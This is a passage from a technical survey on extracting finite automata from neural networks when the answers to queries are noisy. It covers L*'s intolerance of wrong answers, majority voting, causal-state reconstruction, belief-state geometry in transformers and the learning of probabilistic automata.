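Because L* has to match the network's answers, it reproduces mistakes that partitioning methods may smooth over. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained an LSTM that classified only 83 per cent of strings correctly for Tomita's fifth language. The four-state DFA they extracted agreed with the LSTM on every string up to length 15, so its accuracy was also 83 per cent, whereas the automata of Omlin and Giles had been more accurate than their networks. With 10 seconds per extraction, the DFA matched the LSTM perfectly for 25 of 27 languages.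 The worst result was 68 per cent fidelity, for the language in which the fifth symbol from the end must be a 1. The smallest DFA for that language has 32 states, and L* had reached 28 when time ran out.

Reproducing a network's mistakes faithfully requires a large automaton and a lot of computation when the mistakes are irregular. For a network trained on three kinds of brackets, one counterexample exposed several irregularities at once and increased the proposed automaton from 26 states to 47. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav also ran L* on networks that had learned their languages poorly. Finding a counterexample took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but then updating the table could take more than five minutes. They describe L* as intolerant to noise, even though these networks were fully deterministic.

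### What one wrong answer does

The three-state example shows why L* cannot tolerate wrong answers. To check that its table is closed, L* queries 110 and 1101. The string 110 contains two ones, so the correct answer is 0. If the network returns 1 instead, the row for 110 becomes 1, 1, which matches no existing row, so L* creates a fourth state. Correct answers to further queries then establish that a 0 leads from this state back to the state of 11 and a 1 leads to the start.

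The new machine accepts 110, as the table requires. Because L* generalized from one wrong answer about a short string, the machine also accepts 11000, 1110110 and every other string that ends in an odd number of zeros and whose total number of ones leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. These make up a ninth of all long random strings.

More equivalence queries can limit the effect of the wrong answer but not remove it, because every automaton L* proposes must agree with the whole table. If all other answers are right, L* ends with seven states. Three belong to the real language, and the other four are needed only to recognize and accept the string 110. In general, a wrong answer about a string of n symbols can add n + 1 states.

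If the error was temporary, the algorithm can stall. A later run of the network correctly rejects 110, and the search returns it as a counterexample. But the table already records 110 as accepted, and L* has no rule for withdrawing an entry.

### Repeating the question

When errors are independent from one run to the next, a majority vote repairs them. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.1 and L* needs 200 entries. If it asks m times for each entry, with m odd, the vote is wrong when more than half the answers are:

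P(wrong) = Σ C(m, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(m−k), for k from (m + 1)/2 to m

All 200 entries are right with probability (1 − P(wrong))^200.

| Times asked | Chance that one entry is wrong | Chance that all 200 are right | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | less than one in a billion | 200 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.18 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 0.03% | 0.94 | 2,200 |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.99 | 3,000 |

Voting takes only a modest number of repetitions per entry, and that number grows slowly with the size of the table, since each extra pair of repetitions cuts the chance that the entry is wrong to about a third. Voting doesn't require access to the system's state, but each repetition has to start from the same state, so the method can't be used on systems that can't be reset.

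Errors from dynamical noise are harder to correct by majority vote, because they become more frequent as the string gets longer. The parity machine that slips with probability 0.01 per step gives the right answer for a string of 100 symbols only 57 per cent of the time. L* would need roughly 650 runs to make such an entry as reliable as eleven repetitions make it in the table above, and about 38,000 runs for a string of 200 symbols. This is a strong reason to keep counterexamples short. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav also return the shortest one available, but they do so because long ones made the automaton grow without making it generalize.

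Repeating a query does not help against persistent noise, in which the same query always gets the same wrong answer. If the email network were run eleven times on 25.net, it would give the same answer each time. That answer is correct for someone measuring fidelity, but someone trying to recover the rule behind the network would count it as an error, and repeating the query would not reveal it.

### Noise that stays the same

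In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022) tested whether L* can still recover a DFA when the answers to its queries are noisy. They added noise to random DFAs with 10 to 50 states and 3 to 20 symbols, ran an optimized variant of L* on each noisy device, and measured whether the extracted DFA was closer to the original than the device was. All the noise was persistent, meaning that the device always gave the same answer to a repeated query.

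They disturbed the DFAs in three ways. The first flips the answer for each string with a small probability. The second changes each letter of the string with a small probability, then answers correctly for the altered string. The third is deterministic. It assigns a number to each letter and accepts every string whose numbers add up to zero or less, along with every string the original DFA accepts. A finite automaton generally cannot keep such a running total.

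They answered equivalence queries by comparing the proposal with the device on random strings averaging 99 letters. The number of strings rises with each round, from about 1,200 in the first to about 36,000 in the last of the 250 rounds they allowed. The table gives the percentage of random strings on which two machines disagree, for some of their noise levels.

| Disturbance | Device and original DFA | Extracted and original DFA | Extracted DFA and device |
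|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | 1.00 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| Flipped answers | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Flipped answers | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Altered letters | 0.92 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Altered letters | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Altered letters | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Running total | 1.24 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Running total | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Running total | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

L* removed almost all the noise when 0.1 per cent of answers were flipped, but at 1 per cent it increased the noise more than tenfold and extracted a DFA that resembled neither the original DFA nor the noisy device. The change occurred between 0.15 and 0.25 per cent, so L* tolerates very little of this noise. L* never removed the noise caused by the running total, whatever its level, and the extracted DFA was usually closer to the noisy device than to the original.

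Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute the contrast to structure. The running total follows a rule that a larger automaton can partly imitate, whereas random flips follow no rule that the learner could pick up. In support, they prove that the set of strings accepted by a device with flipped answers is, with probability 1, not recursively enumerable, meaning that no computer program could list it. The same holds for altered letters under a mild condition on the DFA. Some condition is necessary, because a DFA that only checks whether a string's length is odd gives the same answer however the letters are altered.

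However, the theorem cannot explain the threshold, because it applies equally to a flip rate of 1 per cent, where L* failed, and 0.1 per cent, where it succeeded. Lack of structure in the wrong answers seems to help only when they are also rare enough to leave most of the table correct.

The seven-state example suggests why rare flips do little harm. Each flip is an isolated exception that takes several states to record, and once L* has recorded it, it affects few random strings. But L* keeps recording more of them. Suppose L* has found the correct 30-state DFA after 30 rounds. It then tests about 5,400 random strings, and at a flip rate of 0.1 per cent, about five of them will have wrong answers. L* takes one of these as a counterexample and continues.

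In an extended study with the same title, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) confirm that the algorithm rarely stopped before the limit and that its DFAs had on average about twice as many states as the originals. They saved the proposal every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that nearly agreed with the last. Where L* had succeeded in reducing the noise, this cut the number of states by about a third with little loss of accuracy.

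They also added a device meant to resemble a protocol that people sometimes violate. The original DFA rejects every string that begins with one forbidden sequence, but the device accepts half of these strings at random. The extracted DFAs were closer to the original than to a DFA that accepts all of these strings. The two distances differed by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.3, so this is weak evidence that L* removes such violations.

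Khmelnitsky and colleagues got their best results with test strings averaging about 100 letters. They suggest that short strings do not distinguish languages well, while long ones lead to overfitting. In their data, the best length changed with the noise, from 199 letters at a flip rate of 0.1 per cent to 19 at 0.25 per cent.

All these devices were disturbed DFAs, not trained networks, and a network's mistakes probably lie between the extremes. A state vector that drifts on long strings produces errors with a pattern, which L* would tend to copy. This would help an auditor find systematic faults, but an extracted DFA is unlikely to contain the network's rare, isolated mistakes, even if it agrees with the network on 99.9 per cent of random strings.

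### Giving some answers less weight

Many networks produce a score before they accept or reject, and L* discards it. Wu (2020), in *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles*, studies a learner that uses it. The oracle gives every string x a score Q(x) between −1 and 1, whose sign is the answer and whose size is the confidence. The cost of an automaton A is the total confidence of the answers it contradicts:

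d(Q, A) = Σ |Q(x)|, over all strings x on which A and the sign of Q(x) disagree

The task is to find the smallest DFA whose cost is at most η. If the network accepts 110 with a confidence near zero, a three-state DFA that rejects it has a cost near zero, and the four extra states are unnecessary. This remedies persistent errors, which repeating queries cannot do, as long as the network is unsure where it is wrong. A confident mistake still has full weight. Wu suggests using other knowledge as well, for example by reducing the confidence for long strings if the network is known to be less accurate on them.

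Wu's first algorithm replaces the exact match between rows with an approximate one. It compares the answers after each new prefix with those after the prefixes it has kept. If the difference from the nearest kept prefix is small, it draws an arrow to that prefix's state. Otherwise, it creates a new state. For a case in which confidence falls geometrically with length, Wu proves that the extracted automaton has no more states than the best DFA, but the bound on its error grows exponentially with the square of the number of states in that DFA. Because the algorithm represents each state by a single prefix, a few wrong answers after that prefix can redirect an arrow and affect every string that uses it, as in the example of 110.

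Wu's alternative uses a general-purpose constraint solver. It ignores strings beyond some length, whose total confidence is at most η, and finds the smallest DFA with a cost of at most η on the remaining strings. This DFA is no larger than the best one for the original problem, and its cost over all strings is at most 2η. The solver may take exponential time.

A learner could also tolerate contradictions by recording how often the network accepted and rejected each string, instead of a single bit, and rebuilding the affected part of the table whenever the majority changed. It could then concentrate repetitions on strings that had already received conflicting answers. This method would still depend on repeated queries giving different answers, so it would not detect errors from persistent noise, which gives the same answer each time a string is queried.

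### Language models that answer differently each time

When L* queries a language model through an online service, the answers can vary for two reasons, which need different treatment. The first is deliberate random sampling. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the service usually draws one at random, with higher scores more likely. The temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high scores, much like τ in the state-regularized networks. Repeating a query averages out this randomness, and a learner that outputs a probabilistic automaton can model it. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, because the service then always takes the token with the highest score.

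Outputs can still differ at temperature zero because of rounding. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the order of addition changes between runs, the last digits of the scores change. When two tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their ranking. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the texts from two runs may diverge completely.

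Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes the changing order mainly to batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together. Batch size varies with load and affects how the server carries out the sums. A common alternative explanation is that the parts of a processor finish in an unpredictable sequence. The lab rejects this as the main cause because the calculation of a typical model usually contains no step that depends on which part finishes first. It says that the problem affects nearly all such services and is not specific to graphics processors.

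One remedy is to make each sum independent of the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, and that all runs match once the calculation is batch-invariant, with an overhead of about 34 per cent. Morph sells code-editing models and promotes their consistency, so the numbers need independent confirmation. They also concern whole outputs, and rounding has far fewer chances to change the result of a membership query that needs only a yes or a no.

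The majority-vote table does not apply to these errors. It is based on every answer having the same probability of being wrong, but rounding leaves most answers unchanged and affects those in which two tokens nearly tie. For such a string, the answer may change in close to half the runs, so a majority vote is little more reliable than a single answer. The runs also may not be independent. Eleven repetitions sent within a few seconds may run under similar server loads and return the same answer, while another eleven sent an hour later return the opposite one. The calculation may be fully deterministic given the input and the batch size, but the person sending the queries cannot see the batch size.

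## Hidden variables and noisy readings of the state

The unseen batch size makes a deterministic calculation look random. Jacobsson expected the same from any system whose state is only partly readable, writing that hidden variables "will be observed as noise". He considered this partial observability typical of the physical world, where nobody can measure a system's whole state without disturbing it. A robot, for example, observes its surroundings only through its sensors. Jacobsson suggested that the search he had proposed for noisy systems might also help here. But that search works by splitting regions, so it cannot separate two states that give identical readings, even though earlier readings often distinguish them.

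### When history restores determinism

Suppose a counter runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then starts again. In binary these numbers are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the observer can read only the high bit, the one on the left. The readings are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. After a single 0, the next reading is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, because the counter may be at 0 or at 1. The same is true after a single 1, so a transition table built from single readings describes a fair coin. Two successive readings identify the count exactly:

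| Last two readings | Count | Next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

White-box algorithms can use the same remedy if the observer joins several successive readings into one longer vector. CrySSMEx can't split identical vectors, but it could split these longer ones if they differ.

Including past readings and inputs makes the transitions deterministic again if the update is deterministic and this history reveals every hidden difference that affects later readings. The history may not reveal a stored bit, for example, if the bit has no effect on the readings until a certain input arrives.

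In other systems the trace exists but may lie too far back. The even process emits ones in blocks of even length, separated by zeros. After a 0 or a complete pair of ones, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but after an unpaired 1 it must be another 1. If an observer remembers only the last ten symbols and all of them are ones, the observer can't tell whether the last pair is complete. A longer memory makes this situation rarer but never rules it out. Henter and Kleijn (2013), in *Picking Up the Pieces*, point out that no finite Markov chain, which predicts from a fixed number of recent symbols, can fully represent this process. But a machine with two states can follow it indefinitely once it has read a 0, because it updates its state at each symbol instead of storing the symbols.

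### Hidden states and hidden inputs

A hidden state doesn't impair black-box extraction if every run begins from the same start state and the observer sees every input, because the input string then determines the state. L* can learn the counter from its high bit alone by resetting it and letting it run for a chosen number of steps. After 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, the current and next readings are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). All four pairs differ, so L* creates four states.

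Hidden inputs are a more serious problem. Suppose a machine waits until it receives a hidden signal together with a visible 1. It then passes through five steps, one per visible symbol, sounds an alarm on the fifth and goes back to waiting. The machine has six states. An observer who sees the symbols but not the signal can't tell which state the machine is in, only which states are possible. Waiting is always possible, and step 3, for example, is possible exactly when the third most recent symbol was a 1. Each of the five steps can be possible or not, so there are 2^5 = 32 different sets of possible states.

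A DFA that reports whether the alarm could be sounding needs all 32 states. It must accept exactly the strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1, the language on which L* ran out of time at 28 states. In general, a machine with n states has 2^n sets of states, and an observer who misses some of the inputs may need a separate automaton state for nearly every set. Building an automaton from these sets is called the subset construction. A start state that varies between runs has a similar effect, because the observer must begin with a set of possible states instead of one.

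These sets record only which states are possible. To work out how likely the alarm is, an observer needs a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state. Although the number of sets is finite, there are infinitely many possible belief states.

### Errors in the readings

Observation noise affects what the observer reads but not the system itself, so over long runs it is much less harmful than dynamical noise. The slipping parity machine becomes less likely to be in the correct state as it runs. If the machine never slips but the observer misreads its state with probability 0.01, the reading is right 99 per cent of the time after any number of steps.

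Small errors may not matter. The three state vectors of the parity network lie at least 1 apart, so an observer who assigns each reading to the nearest vector is always right if the errors are smaller than 0.5. Larger errors can put a reading in the wrong region and produce transition conflicts. If the observer can hold the system in one state and read it many times with independent errors, averaging the readings removes most of the error.

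A breadth-first search can turn observation noise into dynamical noise, because it has to reset the network to stored vectors. If a stored vector contains a reading error, the network restarts from a state it was never in, and the error affects everything that follows. An algorithm that only samples ordinary runs avoids this.

### States made from histories

When single readings are unreliable or incomplete, the observer can define states by what past readings imply about the future. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after either one. This is a probabilistic version of the Nerode criterion. Despite the name, causal states have no obvious connection to causality.

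The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. If there are finitely many causal states, they therefore form a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), which emits symbols at random but has only one possible next state once a symbol is emitted. They are also the smallest set of states that keeps all the information the past contains about the future. The counter has four causal states, one for each pair of readings in the table, and the observer recovers both bits even though it reads only one at a time.

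Causal-state splitting reconstruction, or CSSR, estimates these states from a recording. The user chooses a maximum length L for the stretches of recent history, called suffixes, and a significance level for a statistical test. Starting with the shortest suffixes, CSSR counts how often each symbol followed each one and groups suffixes whose next-symbol frequencies do not differ significantly. It then splits any group in which the same symbol leads from two suffixes to different groups, and repeats this until no such group remains.

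With L = 2, CSSR first groups 00 with 01, because a 1 always follows them, and 11 with 10, because a 0 always follows them. The shorter suffixes, after which 0 and 1 are equally likely, form a third group. Adding a 1 to 00 gives a history ending in 01, which is still in the first group, but adding a 1 to 01 gives one ending in 11, which is in the second. CSSR therefore splits the first group, and it splits the second for the same reason. It discards the third because the counter never returns to it, which leaves the four states of the counter.

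CSSR converges on the true causal states as the recording grows if the probabilities of the future given a history don't change over time, there are finitely many causal states, and each state has some suffix of length at most L that identifies it. The even process meets the last condition even though a run of ones can be ambiguous, because 0 identifies one state and 01 identifies the other. In the worst case, the amount of data CSSR needs grows exponentially with L.

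### How misreading creates infinitely many states

Observation noise often violates the second condition. Take a system with two states, A and B, that stays where it is with probability 0.9 at each step and switches otherwise. The observer misreads the state with probability 0.1 and begins with even odds. Let p be the observer's probability for A after a reading. Before the next reading, this becomes 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), because the system may have switched. If the reading is A, Bayes' rule then gives

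p′ = 0.9 · (0.8p + 0.1) / (0.64p + 0.18)

The denominator is the probability of reading A again. Repeated readings of A give these beliefs:

| Readings of A in a row | Belief that the state is A | Probability that the next reading is A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.805 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.8105 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.8112 |

The beliefs rise toward 0.9863 but never reach it, and near the limit each reading cuts the remaining distance to about a ninth of what it was. No two beliefs are equal, so each number of A's gives a slightly different prediction and is a separate causal state. A PDFA for the readings therefore needs infinitely many states, even though the system has two and a weighted automaton can describe the same readings exactly with two.

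There would be only two causal states if every reading were correct, because each reading would identify the hidden state. Since readings can be wrong, none completely rules out a hidden state, so earlier readings always have some effect on the estimate of the current one.

Henter and Kleijn prove that this happens in a large class of hidden Markov models, which includes this system. When the matrix A of transition probabilities is invertible, the observer's belief vector v changes after symbol σ to

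C_σ · v, where C_σ = diag(b_σ) · Aᵀ

and b_σ lists the probability of σ in each hidden state. Only the direction of v matters, since the observer can rescale it to sum to 1. There are infinitely many causal states if different directions always give different predictions for the next symbol and some set of symbols meets three conditions:

1. Every hidden state can emit each of these symbols.
2. Their matrices C_σ are all invertible.
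3. For every v, at least one of these matrices has eigenvalues of different absolute size along the eigenvectors that make up v.

The proof repeats the symbol from the third condition. Each repetition multiplies the parts of v by different factors, so their ratio keeps rising or keeps falling, and the direction never returns to an earlier value. The full theorem also covers transition matrices that are not invertible. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a program can check a slightly stricter version of them for any model.

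This explains why more data can make CSSR's output worse. In the example, the predictions after runs of three and four A's differ by about 0.0006. By a rough calculation, a test needs about three million examples of each run to detect that difference. As the recording grows, CSSR detects more of these small differences and adds states that hardly improve its predictions. Henter and Kleijn report that on real data the number of states typically grows rapidly with L. In one study of recognizing names in text, the large models from high values of L also performed worse than the small ones.

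### Ignoring small differences

Henter and Kleijn's remedy, robust causal states (RCS), changes only the statistical test. An ordinary test detects smaller differences as the number of examples grows. RCS instead treats each suffix as if it had at most a fixed number of examples, n_max, even when the frequencies come from many more. More data makes the frequencies more precise but never makes the test sensitive enough to separate suffixes that differ only slightly.

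RCS provably recovers the states of the undisturbed process if the disturbance is small. Let d_min be the smallest difference between the next-symbol probabilities of suffixes that the undisturbed process distinguishes. Suppose the disturbance changes the probabilities after any suffix by at most d. Two suffixes from the same state differ by at most 2d, while two from different states differ by at least d_min − 2d. A threshold can separate the two cases if d is less than a quarter of d_min.

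In the two-state example, d_min is 0.8, so this condition requires misreading to change the probabilities by less than 0.2. After a single reading of A, misreading lowers the probability of another A from 0.9 to 0.756, which is within the limit. But after a B followed by an A, the A may well be a misreading, so the probability falls to 0.60, and the change exceeds the limit. The guarantee therefore holds for L = 1 but not for L = 2, though RCS may still succeed without it.

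The theorem also requires that the disturbance not change which strings of length L + 1 are possible. The counter fails this requirement because, without noise, it never gives three equal readings in a row, but a single misreading can produce them. Many deterministic systems also never produce certain strings, so the guarantee doesn't cover many of the systems for which an observer would want a DFA.

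Henter and Kleijn tested RCS and CSSR on a two-state system that stays in its current state with probability 2/3 and that the observer misreads with probability 0.1. They ran 200 trials per recording length, with lengths from a thousand to a hundred million symbols and L = 2, 4, 6 and 8. RCS recovered the two-state structure in every trial with at least a million symbols. With more than 100,000 symbols, CSSR never recovered it and usually returned a larger model.

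The test favored RCS in one respect. Henter and Kleijn had designed the system, so they could calculate d_min and set n_max to put the threshold near half of it. For an unknown system, they suggest trying different settings and looking for a small model, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that a small model is the right one.

Recovering the structure is also different from knowing the current state. The machine that RCS returns treats the latest symbol as the state, so in the two-state example an observer who relied on it would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. An observer who updated beliefs would be about 98.5 per cent sure of the state after three equal readings. Beliefs are better for tracking the system, even though the small machine describes it better.

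### Transformers that represent beliefs

Like this observer, a language model reads symbols produced by a hidden process and predicts the next one. If the model predicts well by tracking beliefs, its state vectors may form an infinite set, even though the model contains no noise and an auditor can read every number in it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found evidence of this in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. One of these Markov models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about its hidden state consists of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all the beliefs form a fractal. The layers of a transformer add their results to a vector at each position in the text, called the residual stream. Shai and colleagues fitted a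 linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. They still did when the map was fitted on 20 per cent of the data and tested on the rest. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

Mess3 alone can't show that the network tracks beliefs, because each belief corresponds to a different prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but differ about later ones. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances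 between next-symbol predictions, R² was 0.31. The match required the vectors from all layers together, so an auditor who read only the final layer would have missed distinctions that the network had made earlier.

The hidden processes in these experiments had at most five states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks compute beliefs by updating them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the computation in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Bayes' rule works step by step, with each belief depending on the one before, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that collects information from earlier positions, handles those positions in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, and that the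 corrections shrink exponentially with distance.

For the two-state system above, simply adding the corrections in their equation can give an impossible probability. A current reading of A raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9, a correction of 0.4, and the same reading one step earlier gives a correction of 0.32. Adding both to 0.5 gives 1.22, whereas the correct belief is 0.976. In the trained transformers, the vectors after attention likewise formed a fractal that differed from the correct one. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, turned it into the correct arrangement.

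The beliefs read from a network may never match the correct ones exactly. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, and the error in the beliefs read from them kept falling. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the error later rose again and began to level off. One possible explanation is that a transformer of finite size can't express the correct beliefs exactly, so the network settles on a close approximation.

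More recently, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, they gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these sequences and had to infer the process from context. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols. After that, a linear map could recover the correct beliefs from their activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the fit was better than next-symbol predictions alone could explain. For the other two, explanations based on beliefs and on next-symbol predictions were partly or completely indistinguishable.

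Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief with the encoding of a different belief. The models' predictions shifted toward those implied by the new belief, but not when the replacement was an unrelated random belief. This is evidence that the models use the encoded information, but weaker evidence that they use all of it, because each belief includes a prediction for the next symbol, which might cause the shift by itself. One model's predictions were also typically only as accurate as those of a predictor that knows the last three to five symbols, even though its activations contained more information. An automaton built from decoded beliefs could therefore have states that make little difference to the model's output.

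The evidence is weaker for text that resembles natural language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) trained a small transformer on text written by a language model while a hidden variable, with eight values arranged in a ring, slightly altered that model's activations. The best linear map recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current value 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer. But a transformer trained on text in which the variable jumped between values without following the ring reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore requires only inferring the current value from recent words, without using the pattern of the variable's movement.

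Natural text presumably depends on many hidden variables, so a single joint belief over all of them would be very large. For ten independent variables with two values each, it would have to cover 1,024 combinations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which networks instead represented a separate belief for each variable, which takes ten numbers in this example, and extends the idea to variables that influence one another.

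A network that tracked beliefs about Mess3 perfectly would have infinitely many states with different futures, so no finite automaton could match it exactly. But *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that contexts with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions about the future. If two beliefs differ by moving 1 per cent of the probability from one hidden state to another, the probability of any future event differs by at most 1 per cent. Grouping nearby beliefs is therefore much safer than grouping nearby points of the doubling map, whose outputs soon differ completely. An automaton that regroups beliefs after every symbol can still accumulate errors, so its builder has to measure how far ahead it predicts well.

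### Finding the cause of a transition conflict

None of these works provides a complete test for why a state has several outcomes, but their arguments suggest one that combines refining the partition, adding history, and rerunning the system from an exactly restored state. This test is an inference from the sources, none of which applies it to a trained network.

| Cause of the conflict | Refine the partition | Add history | Rerun from the same full state |
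|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse partition | Conflict disappears | Conflict often disappears | Same outcome every time |
| Unread variable | Conflict remains | Conflict disappears if the past reveals the variable | Same outcome every time |
| Noise in the update | Conflict remains | Conflict remains | Outcomes differ, and the difference can persist |
| Misreading | Conflict remains | Conflict usually shrinks but remains | Readings differ at isolated steps |

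The observer should refine the partition before adding history, because history can also make up for distinctions that a coarse partition misses, which hides the problem. In the k-means example, one region contained both (0, 0) and (0, 1). The last two inputs and regions identify the vector in all but some of the cases where both inputs were ones. An observer who added history first might therefore conclude that the network had a variable that was not recorded, even though the recorded vectors already contained everything needed.

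Refinement has to remove the conflict on fresh data. Chaotic systems can fail this check too, so failing it doesn't prove that the system is noisy or only partly readable. If the observer has only a few symbols instead of numerical readings, there is nothing to refine.

Adding history requires an unbroken recording of both readings and inputs. With two possible readings and no inputs, ten steps of history give up to 1,024 cases, and each needs enough data for a reliable estimate. If history removes the conflict after refinement has failed, the cause is an unread variable that left a trace in the history. If the conflict remains but the outcome becomes more predictable, the observer may be misreading the state, as in the two-state system, or the history may only partly reveal an unread variable. If history changes nothing, the observer still can't tell noise in the update from a variable that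 left no trace.

Rerunning the system from a saved state can settle that question. An observer can often save and restore a full state without understanding it, for example by copying a program's entire memory. If each saved state always leads to the same outcome, but two saved states with identical readings lead to different outcomes, the system has an unread variable. If one saved state leads to different outcomes on the same input, either the update is random or something outside the saved state affects it. Misreading would also make the runs look different, but only at the misread steps, whereas two parity machines stay in opposite states after one of them updates incorrectly.

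The rerun can fail to reveal noise for two reasons. A simulation usually produces its noise with a random-number generator, whose state is part of the program's memory. If the observer restores that state too, the noise repeats exactly and the system looks deterministic. Rare noise also takes many reruns to detect. If noise changes the result of an update with probability 0.01, ten reruns will all agree about 90 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a changed result.

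An observer can perform all three operations on a network simulated on their own computer. A customer of an online language model can send the same text again but can't restore the batch size, so different answers show only that something besides the text affects the output. A biological specimen can't be rerun at all because, as Jacobsson points out, nobody can put a cell back into exactly the same state. An observer of such a system can explain the same probabilities by noise or by a variable that can't be traced, and can tell the two apart only by finding a way to measure more of the state.

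## Replacing deterministic automata with probabilistic and weighted ones

An observer who can't remove a transition conflict can record how often each outcome occurs instead of choosing one. This gives a stochastic machine, whose transitions have probabilities. In 1997, Peter Tiňo and Vladimir Vojtek published a method for extracting such machines from recurrent networks. For the parity machine that slips with probability 0.01, the right stochastic machine has two states and transition probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. It matches the slipping machine on inputs of every length, which no DFA can do.

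### What the probabilities mix together

To predict the next symbol, a stochastic machine also needs output probabilities, which can come from the training data or from the network. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková counted which symbols followed each region in the training sequence, so their prediction models didn't use the network's output. Suppose b follows 60 per cent of the visits to some region, while the network predicts b there with probability 0.8. A machine built from the counts gives 0.6, which may make it more accurate than the network but doesn't show that the network is overconfident. A machine meant to be faithful to the network therefore has to use 0.8.

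The transition probabilities have a different problem. Over a single step, noise in the update, a coarse partition and an unread variable still look alike. Over several steps they differ, because a stochastic machine draws each transition afresh, using only the current region and symbol. Three systems from the earlier sections show what happens:

| Source of the probabilities | One-step table | Prediction over several steps | Actual behavior |
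|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: the slipping parity machine | 99 to 1 | Correct state after 100 symbols with probability 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Coarse partition: the k-means region M | 97 to 3 on a 0 | In region N after a 1 and then 50 zeros with probability 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Unread variable: the counter's high bit | 50 to 50 | A given reading repeats twice more with probability 0.25 | Never |

In the second row, the stochastic machine has a 3 per cent chance of leaving M at every 0, so the chance that it has left grows with each one. The network leaves M at the first 0 or not at all, depending on whether it was at (0, 1) or (0, 0). Comparing predictions with recordings several steps ahead therefore tests whether a stochastic machine is adequate, without needing a finer partition. If the test fails, it doesn't show whether the partition or an unread variable caused the failure.

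### Learning a PDFA with a tolerance

Most trained networks update their state vectors deterministically, so their transitions need no probabilities. In a language model, only the next symbol is probabilistic, so a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) suits it better than a general stochastic machine.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to learn PDFAs. Each table entry holds the probability that the network gives to the last symbol of a string, given the symbols before it, rather than the yes or no used in L*. A recurrent network can reach an unlimited number of state vectors, each with slightly different predictions, so requiring identical rows, as L* does, would make nearly every prefix a separate state. Weiss and colleagues therefore count two rows as equal if no entry differs by more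 than a tolerance t.

They compare conditional probabilities because the probability of a whole string shrinks as the string grows. If two symbols are equally likely at each step, every four-symbol string has probability 0.0625. With a tolerance of t = 0.1, all strings of that length or longer would look the same.

The tolerance makes equality non-transitive. Suppose the next symbol is always a or b, and the network's probabilities for a after three prefixes are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66. With t = 0.1, the first prefix matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.16. The second prefix can therefore be grouped with either the first or the third. If the learner merged every matching pair, a chain of such prefixes could group 0.50 with 0.98.

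The table's rows also depend on the order in which the learner processes the prefixes. When it checks whether the table is closed, it adds a row only for a prefix that matches no existing row. If it starts with the prefix with 0.58, it adds no row for the other two, but if it starts with the one with 0.50, it adds another row for the one with 0.66.

Weiss and colleagues handle this with four rounds of clustering:

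1. Group the prefixes roughly by the similarity of their rows.
2. Split any group in which the same symbol leads to different groups.
3. Split the groups further until all members of a group match one another pairwise.
4. Repeat the second step, because the third may have created new transition conflicts.

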